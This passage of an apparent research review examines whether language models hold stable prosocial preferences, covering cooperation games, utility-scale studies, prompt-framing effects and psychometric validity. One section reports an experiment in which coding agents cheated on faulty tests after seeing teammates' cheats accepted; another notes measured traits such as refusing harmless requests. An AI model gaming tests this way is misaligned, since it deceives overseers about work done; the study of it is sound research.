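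Part of the inconsistency comes from prompt format. Swapping the order in which the dilemma's two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Because an irrelevant change can shift cooperation this much, a model's rank in any one game is weak evidence of its preferences.

Bin Tareaf also checked whether the models' behaviour matched published results for people. For the last four rows, he counted a match only if the difference was reliably within a margin set in advance, such as 10 points for public goods contributions.

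| Measure | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |
| First-round public goods contribution | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Last-round public goods contribution | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |

The match in the first round may be a coincidence. People's average of 50% comes from a mix of generous and selfish players, but a model that tends to pick the middle of any range would also contribute half. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first and last rounds of every run. People contribute less as the game goes on, partly because others give less than they expected, but seven of the 11 models contributed more at the end than at the start.

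People have less reason to cooperate with someone they won't meet again, but most of the small models tested in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) didn't respond to that difference. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5% when partners changed between rounds. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%.

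A model with a higher cooperation rate can also give less. In a public goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude had a cooperation rate of 100% and contributed an average of 10 of its 20 tokens, while Gemini had a rate of 96% and contributed 12. Which model looks more prosocial depends on whether researchers count cooperative choices or tokens.

### Reasoning, memory and training

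Every reasoning model in Li and Shirado's table gave and cooperated less than the non-reasoning model it was compared with. Adding reasoning steps to a single model had a similar effect. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first.

In Affonso's games, most of which were repeated, reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). A model that reasons carefully about a one-shot dilemma will conclude that defecting has the higher payoff, while in a repeated game it can also conclude that cooperating does. Repetition can't fully explain the result, though, because telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its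 cooperation by 99 points in Bin Tareaf's repeated dilemma.

The amount of history in the prompt also affects how much a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the prompt showed more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when the prompt showed the last two rounds, but in 20.6% when it showed the last 80.

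The effect of longer histories on cooperation differed between games. Gemma-3-12B stayed cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma however much history it saw, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the real history with an invented record of cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation, so prompt length was not the main cause. A defection stays visible for many rounds in a long history, and the models may keep responding to it.

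The same experiments offer some evidence that a common tendency underlies cooperation in different games. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game alone. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 points. The researchers chose the examples for the reasoning they contained, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to think ahead.

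To find where the sensitivity to history comes from, several of the same researchers compared seven open models before and after post-training (*COOPSHIFT*; Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the pretrained versions, 8 points in versions trained on example answers, and 11 points in versions then trained further on preferences or rewards. With 40 rounds visible, the post-trained versions also cooperated less on average than the pretrained ones in all six games that offered a simple choice between cooperating and not.

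This doesn't necessarily mean that post-training makes models more selfish, because in one game it may have replaced near-random choices with deliberate ones. Players in that game could give up some of their own payoff to benefit two others. The pretrained models did so 53% to 54% of the time, whether the benefit was large or barely worth the sacrifice, which is about as often as a model choosing at random between two options would. Random choice can't explain the results of every game, however, because the pretrained models cooperated well over half the time in some of the others.

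The *COOPSHIFT* experiments also show that the results of the final-round test can differ between games. The researchers told models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. A likely next round raised restraint in using a shared resource from 43.9% to 59.0%, but contributions to a public good barely changed (73.7% and 73.2%).

### Newer models

Two studies from October 2026 include more recent models than Affonso's but cover far fewer games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Six players paid into a pool over ten rounds to try to reach a shared target. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying in the last round mostly when the group had already reached the target, so its money was no longer needed. Qwen3-235B tended to stop because it was the last round, regardless of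 how much was in the pool. A simple count of last-round defections would not distinguish the two models.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 choose from menus of options. Some options benefited another AI system but left the model worse off, and one gave the other system 10,000 credits but ended the model's own run. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices depended on how similar the other system was to it, including whether they had similar goals.

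Sol became much less willing to give up anything when the prompt described repeated evaluations. The paper concludes that Sol acts on a mix of concern for others and self-interest, but neither motive easily explains the drop. A fixed concern for others shouldn't depend on repetition, and a self-interested player should have more reason to cooperate when it expects to meet the same kind of partner again.

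## Whether preferences survive a change of task or framing

A model may cooperate in one game and defect in another without any change in its preferences, because the games can differ in their payoffs, their rules and the other player's options. A cleaner test keeps the choice the same and changes only its context, such as the layout of the prompt or the task the model is working on.

If a model gives away half its money when its instructions come as a paragraph and nothing when they come as bullet points, at least one of the two results is an artefact of the prompt. But a change of stakes, partner or purpose may reasonably affect what the model does, just as a kind person might bargain harder for a client than for themselves. Such a shift can even be evidence of a disposition if it goes in the direction we would expect from someone who cares about others.

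In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a change as relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory, and as irrelevant if it affects only how the researchers wrote the experiment down.

### The case for stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

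The researchers looked for a utility scale that would reproduce these choices, meaning a single line on which every outcome has a position. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for the fact that a model doesn't always give the same answer. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts the gap between the outcomes into a probability, using the normal distribution. If A is one unit above B and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time. If the gap is two units, it should choose A 98% of the time. A computer adjusts all the values until the predictions match the model's choices as closely as possible.

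Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, don't fit such a scale, but in the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a circle. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's scale on pairs they had left out of the fitting. It correctly predicted 92.0% of the model's preferences, compared with 50.3% when the choices were random. The preferences of more capable models generally fitted a scale better.

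GPT-4o also chose its favoured outcome in an average of 90.3% of repeats. If swapping the options completely reversed its answer for a pair, that pair's figure would be 50%, so this can have happened in at most about a fifth of pairs.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) that this coherence survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing, different option labels and unrelated text placed before the question. None of these changes should matter. The results show that the preferences aren't just a product of one wording, but not that a model would have the same preferences while doing a different job.

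A utility scale can also fit a fixed set of outcomes well but fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. Similarly, a model that gives up 15 points so that another player gains 35 should give them up for a gain of 50.

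GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The scoring is harsh because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but it also lets a model pass by always rejecting all seven.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Most of their 500 outcomes have little in common, so many choices are easy, while two neighbouring versions of one outcome are often nearly tied. Models may have a stable overall ranking but choose inconsistently between close options. That would be a problem for the Slider Measure, where neighbouring options differ by only a few points.

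### The same choice inside a writing task

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices depend on the deployment context, meaning the larger task within which it makes them. They put pairwise choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. In each, one line before the question set the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. A fifth version asked the question without a writing task. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million decisions.

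Half of the experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Llama-3.3-70B's choices showed a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons between two writing tasks, 10% of comparisons between paraphrases of the same question, and 5% of comparisons between temperatures. At the usual threshold, about 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance, so the writing task did influence the model's choices, but temperature probably didn't.

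The other half repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and threats to the AI itself. The broad ordering hardly changed between contexts. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, and an outcome moved by 2.5 places. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. If preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving a sum of money has a utility of 0.5, the exchange rate is 4. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio ranged across models from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model.

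The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so chance alone would produce some of the gap. The typical ratio between two contexts picked at random was about 1.55. Exchange rates are also unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, because a small change in that utility can double the rate. This probably explains the most extreme results, such as ratios of more than 38 for one pair in 20.

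It's also unclear whether the writing task should affect a model's choices. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what Reddit's readers would like, and a video blog script is written in the user's voice. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. Still, some differences between tasks are hard to defend. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article.

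These choices concern countries and states of the world, not sharing with a partner, so they bear on SVO only by analogy. The closest equivalent of an exchange rate is w, the weight on the other person's payoff. If w rose 2.47-fold, from 0.3 to 0.74, the SVO angle of someone who strictly followed the formula would rise from 7.8 to 37.1 degrees, moving them from individualistic to prosocial. A similar proportional rise, from 0.1 to 0.25, would not change the angle.

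The correlation of 0.96 compares the ranks of outcomes within one model, so it does not show whether the most generous model in one context is also the most generous in another. Trhlik and colleagues compared models in a smaller experiment, in which nine models wrote texts that software scored for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings in different contexts agreed moderately, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the models scored so close together that small changes could reorder them.

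### Moral wording and page layout

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of framing more directly by having pairs of identical models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 games in each condition. The neutral version called the two actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moral version with the same payoffs described the actions as cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting that person for personal gain.

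The researchers also varied the layout of the persona prompt, presenting it as a paragraph, bullet points or a table. The prompt told the model to maximize its own long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. The table below shows how each change affected cooperation, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2 |
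| Persona from paragraph to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona from paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

Moral wording clearly made GPT-5.2 more cooperative. It had a small effect on DeepSeek, and the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. The experiment tested moral wording only on models instructed to pursue their own payoff. The effect might be larger without those instructions.

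In all four models, the persona's layout mattered more than the moral wording. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph, but only 23% when it was written as bullet points. The two texts are nearly identical, but the bullet points include a separate command to "stay strategic and competitive". The table contains the same command, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph.

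Part of the effect comes from the two copies reacting to each other, because one defection can provoke many more. Against scripted opponents, the difference between the paragraph and bullet-point layouts averaged 27 points for GPT-5.2. But the difference between the paragraph and table layouts, which was negligible when two copies played each other, averaged 59 points. A researcher who tested only one kind of opponent could have wrongly concluded that a layout made little difference.

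### Suggested numbers

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested whether defaults, which are suggested values that the user can change, affect how much models take from others or contribute to a group. Seven models played two one-shot games for four players. In one, each player took between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource that loses value as the group takes more. In the other, the players lost most of their money unless they contributed at least 60 units in total.

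Each prompt contained a suggested number, followed by one of four sentences. The table shows how many percentage points each version added, on average, to the probability that a model chose the suggested number.

| What the sentence told the model | Shared resource | Group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The number is pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| The number has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
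| The number is shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests the number, and you should choose your preferred one | 70 | 32 |

A model might reasonably treat a suggestion from "the system" as advice. It's harder to justify responding differently to "pre-filled" and "shown by default", since both wordings leave the model free to choose. Yet when the suggestion was to take 26 tokens, more than was best for either the model or the group, Qwen3.5-9B took exactly 26 with a probability of 90% after "pre-filled" and 0% after "shown by default".

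A model's susceptibility to suggestions didn't carry over between games either. With the "pre-selected" sentence, a suggestion added an average of 63 points for GPT-5.4 in the shared-resource game and 4 in the contribution game. For Llama 3.3, it added 35 points in the shared-resource game and 97 in the contribution game.

### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the choices of a player who puts a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, because the value of every option changes by the same factor. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using ten payoff scales that ranged from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, in five languages.

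| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

All five models' choices changed with the scale of the payoffs by more than chance would explain, but the size of the change varied widely between models. Changing the units alone could move Grok from the least cooperative of the five to the most cooperative. The largest changes came at the smallest scales, where many payoffs were fractions. Raising the payoffs far above their original values had no consistent effect. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o's choices barely changed when a point was worth $5,000 instead of $50.

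The language of the prompt affected both how much the models cooperated and how much their cooperation changed with scale. Within each model, that change was about twice as large in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the payoffs as penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward, so differences between those languages and the others may come from the contradictory instructions.

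Each prompt told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told that they were selfish, whatever the payoff scale. When told that it was selfish, Claude Haiku cooperated 22 points more if no payoff was above 1, but 21 points less at larger scales. Misunderstanding may also explain this strange result, but Han and colleagues don't identify the cause.

Models would show this reversal if they read the penalties as rewards. Mutual cooperation carried a penalty of 2 for each player, and mutual defection a penalty of 6. A lone defector received no penalty, while the partner received a penalty of 10. If these numbers were rewards, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped, so a selfish model would choose the option that the researchers counted as cooperation. Some of the apparent effect of payoff size could therefore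 be a change in how often models misread the game. Asking the models which outcome was best for them would help test this.

### A teammate's example

Social setting can also greatly affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

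When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86%. The rate rose less for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

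Much of the effect may not depend on having a teammate. When the record presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. The record showed agents a method that worked, and the label implied that the method was allowed. Permission alone had a large effect. Among agents working alone who were told that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not told this and had an empty record.

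The effect also depended on what remained in the conversation. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These results don't measure SVO, because breaking a rule about tests is different from giving little weight to another person's payoff. But they do show that testing a model alone can badly mispredict its behavior in a team, and that models can differ greatly in how far they follow others. The ranking of models may not be stable, though. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

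### How framing affects people

People also respond to how researchers describe a game. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students play the same prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when it was called the Community Game, and about one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game. The students' reputations for being cooperative did not predict their choices.

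That difference of roughly 30 points is larger than the effect of moral wording on any of the four models that Ye and colleagues tested. Players can also take a game's name as a hint about how their partner will behave, and people cooperate much more when they expect cooperation in return. A model that cooperated less in the Wall Street Game would be doing what people do, so the change alone would not show that it lacks a prosocial disposition.

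People follow suggested numbers too. Montero-Porras and colleagues compared their models with people who had played the shared-resource game in an earlier experiment. They measured how far the average choice moved towards the suggested number, where 100% means that the average equalled it.

| Suggested number of tokens to take | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (close to the best for the group) | 44% | 110% |
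| 23 (more than self-interest recommends) | 63% | 59% |

On average, the models responded much more strongly than people did to the cooperative suggestion and about as strongly to the selfish one, but individual models differed widely. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite other research in which suggestions and similar nudges affected models considerably more than they affected people.

The size of the stakes also affects human cooperation, but Han and colleagues note that the effects are usually modest. Claude Haiku's range of 8 points might be normal for people, but Grok's range of 64 points would be unusual. It would also be very surprising if people's cooperation fell by 75 points because their instructions were formatted as bullet points. A layout effect that large is evidence against a model having a stable disposition, even if we require only as much stability as people show.

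## Whether the score predicts behaviour

A score could stay the same through every change of order, wording and layout and still be useless to someone choosing a model, because it might be unrelated to anything the model does outside the test. Psychologists check for this by measuring convergent validity, the extent to which different tests of the same property agree, and predictive validity, the extent to which a score predicts the behaviour that the property should influence. In people, social value orientation (SVO) correlates with cooperation at only about 0.2 to 0.3.

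A low correlation can mean different things, depending on what the researchers compared. Most studies compare models with one another to see whether those with the highest scores also behave most generously. Some compare many runs of a single model. Others use a test to infer how much weight a model puts on other people, then check whether that weight predicts how much the same model gives in a game. If ten models all put the same weight on other people, their scores can't predict which will give most, but the shared weight might still predict how much each will give.

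### Self-ratings and forced choices

Self-ratings are the easiest measure of a model's altruism to collect. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared them with two other measures in 24 models. The models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism. They also sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest". They then chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, they could spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move.

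| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word sorting and self-ratings | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-ratings and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

Andric concludes that word associations don't predict behaviour, but is more cautious about self-ratings. All three intervals include zero, but they also include correlations well above the one between SVO and cooperation in humans. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 24 models would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between word sorting and choices was −0.63, which shows how far off a correlation from a small sample can be.

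The measures themselves may also have weakened the correlations. "Generous" means willing to give to others, so the sorting task mostly tests English vocabulary, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. The choices were also noisy, because at the low temperature Andric used, a model nearly always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so each model's result depends on little more than 17 separate choices. Chance alone could then produce a standard deviation of up to about 11 percentage points among equally altruistic models, and the observed standard deviation was 8.8.

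Andric's main finding is that models overstate their altruism by about 12 points. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the way up the scale, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. The interval for the gap runs from 7.1 to 16.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the two percentages can't be compared directly, because the choice rate depends on how large a sacrifice the altruistic options require. One scenario, for example, asks whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it. With smaller sacrifices, the same models would probably have chosen altruistically more often, and the gap might have disappeared. A fairer test would ask models to predict their own choices, as Andric recommends for future tests.

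The scenarios also asked the model to advise a friend, because Andric wanted to discourage stock answers. The study therefore compares the model's ratings of itself with its views on what someone else should do. A model's advice can differ a lot from its own behaviour, as Llama 4 Scout's advice and gifts did in the dictator game.

Another difficulty is that the models must choose between two extremes. In an earlier version, each scenario included a balanced third option, and every model chose it every time. Removing that option revealed differences between the models, but only in situations where they couldn't do what they would normally do.

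### Broad traits and specific intentions

Research on personality questionnaires has found a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 post-trained models with questionnaires about self-control and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to side with a user's opinion).

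Only about 24% of the links between a trait score and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

With this design, a failure to predict behaviour is weaker evidence against a stable disposition than it seems. The researchers analysed each model separately, using runs that differed only in temperature, random seed and a default system prompt. If a model's traits were perfectly stable, any differences between its runs would be noise, and random differences in questionnaire scores can't predict random differences in how the model plays a card game. A model with very stable traits would therefore fail the test, as would a model with none.

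Several of the same researchers suspected that the questions had been too general, and returned to the problem in June 2026 in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. The researchers therefore compared Big Five questions, such as whether the model is cautious, with questions about the task itself, such as whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

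The table shows correlations between answers to the specific questions and behaviour, averaged over 11 models.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average correlation for the three tasks in a shared conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. The most predictive Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. On a fourth task, which measured stereotyping, the correlation was strongly negative in both settings. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes stereotyped more. The researchers had expected this because people who try to suppress a bias can show a similar effect.

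When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, models' self-reports predicted their sycophancy largely because the questionnaire had changed their behaviour. The questions asked models to consider a particular way of behaving, and the models tended to adopt it. Models gave similar self-reports whether the task was in the same conversation or a separate one (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one setting was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02).

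In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across the tasks. Persona prompts made most self-reports more repeatable, but did not make any other model's self-reports predict its behaviour.

None of these tasks involved sharing or cooperation, but the same thing could easily happen with SVO. A model that has just chosen six equal splits on the Slider Measure may continue that pattern in a public goods game later in the same conversation. A deployed agent won't normally have taken the test first, so researchers who want to predict its behaviour should run the test and the game in separate conversations.

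### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things. Models differ in ways that people mostly don't, such as how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about such habits and had each model answer every question 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

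The behavioural evidence came from 2,500 answers that the models wrote to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated some of the answers, and three AI judges rated all of them. On average, the models' self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Twenty-five models are too few to estimate the correlation for any one factor precisely, but the average is precise enough to rule out a moderate overall link.

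Human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51, so both reflected real differences between models, and noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet their ratings of it correlated with the models' self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded. Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though that figure is uncertain.

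The questionnaire's two formats, direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits, also ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −0.07). The questionnaire therefore lacked convergent validity between its formats, despite its high reliability.

AI judges can also hide such failures. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher using only AI judges would have concluded that the scale worked fairly well. Anyone who uses one model to judge how prosocial another model's behaviour is runs the same risk.

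### Why questionnaires look more coherent than behaviour

Models may give consistent answers to a questionnaire because they can recognize what it measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open models. The researchers measured how likely each model was to write various replies to real user questions. Earlier research had linked each reply to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely it resembled their own thinking.

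Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings of a model's ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the model's replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. The models' answers became less consistent when the researchers rewrote questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. People's questionnaire answers, however, predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies and questionnaires were measuring related things.

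The Slider Measure doesn't mention kindness or generosity, but its request to divide points with "another participant" is plainly about sharing, so a model can infer which answer looks good. This is harder to infer when the choice is an inconspicuous part of a larger task.

People's actions don't match their stated values very well either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models and 47 people filled in a values questionnaire and then chose between actions in everyday dilemmas. The correlation between the values they stated and the values their choices reflected was 0.32 for models and slightly higher, 0.41, for people.

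The models were also far more alike than the people were. Any two models' choices in the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, while correlations between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is noise, because most models answered 75,000 questions and each person answered about 107. But if models give nearly identical everyday advice, no score could predict which gives the most prosocial advice. Cooperation games are a better test in this respect, because models' cooperation rates range from almost zero to over 70%.

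### SVO and the Centipede Game

A choice test should predict behaviour better than a self-rating, since the model must at least give up hypothetical points to score as prosocial. The most direct check on the Slider Measure is in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, where the eight models that took the test also played the Centipede Game.

The pot in this game starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each of six turns. Whoever takes it gets three-quarters, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes it, both players get nothing in one version of the game and 140 points each in the other. A selfish player who expects a selfish partner will take the pot at once. The partner would take it at the sixth turn, so the player does better by taking it at the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

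In most turns, the best move depends on what the partner will do next, but this isn't true of the last turn in the version with an equal ending. There, the player can take 180 points and leave the partner 60, or pass and give both players 140. Passing loses the player 40 points and gains the partner 80, so a player whose weight on the partner's payoff, w, is above 0.5 should pass. If the Slider Measure predicts any choice in the game, it should predict this one.

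GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of that version. GPT-5.4, which came out less than six months later, always took the pot from the third turn on. At most turns, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took it. Saponara and colleagues found no link in either version between a model's average SVO angle and the average turn at which its game ended.

This is weak evidence that no link exists. With eight models, only a correlation above about 0.71 would be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would have had roughly a 10% chance of detecting it. The average ending turn also depends partly on what a model predicts its partner will do, so it measures concern for others less directly than the last move alone.

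Some of the models may not have understood the game. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B usually failed the comprehension test, which required correct answers to all six questions, so a model that kept missing one question would fail. Both GPT models nearly always missed the question about what a player receives after passing if the partner then takes the pot. A player needs to know this to judge how much it could lose by passing. Excluding these three models leaves only five, and a correlation across five models would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant.

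Even so, the Slider Measure seems to capture anything stable less well than the game does. Each model played fairly steadily across the two versions and the two kinds of prompt, while SVO angles shifted with the prompt and the order of the options. GPT-5.4's angle changed between the two kinds of prompt, but its play hardly did. A score that varies so much for irrelevant reasons can't predict steady behaviour well.

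Steady play doesn't necessarily reflect steady preferences, though. People played differently depending on whether the game ended with nothing or an equal split, as they should. Most of the models didn't, so they may have been following a general rule about such games rather than weighing the payoffs. They do pass more often when a prompt assigns them a prosocial SVO profile, but that doesn't show what they prefer without one.

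### Fifteen tests and three dilemmas

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated the same preferences twice for each model, once from choice tests and once from games, and checked whether the two estimates agreed. This method doesn't depend on comparing a handful of models.

The models tested were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each took 15 tests, six about sharing with another person (including the Slider Measure) and nine about protecting the environment. Each model also played three dilemmas with one partner, for one to five rounds. One was a public goods game. Another was a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose some or all of the money they keep unless their contributions reach a threshold. The third was a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both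 players draw on a shared stock and each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises.

The partner followed a fixed rule, such as always contributing five tokens or copying the model's last move, and the prompt stated the rule. This removes the main reason a player with a fixed weight might behave differently in a test and a game, which is uncertainty about whether the partner will cooperate.

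The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome as follows:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + v × environmental outcome

Here m, e and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and e is negative for someone who likes unequal outcomes. (The paper also divides the result by 10, which only changes the units.) The term closest to SVO is a, the partner's share of the weight on money. Leaving equality aside, a corresponds to a w of a / (1 − a) in the basic SVO formula, so w is 0 when the partner's payoff has no weight (a = 0) and 1 when both payoffs have equal weight (a = 0.5).

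Like Cook and colleagues, the researchers allowed for inconsistent choices by making options with higher values more likely:

probability of an option = exp(β × its value) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

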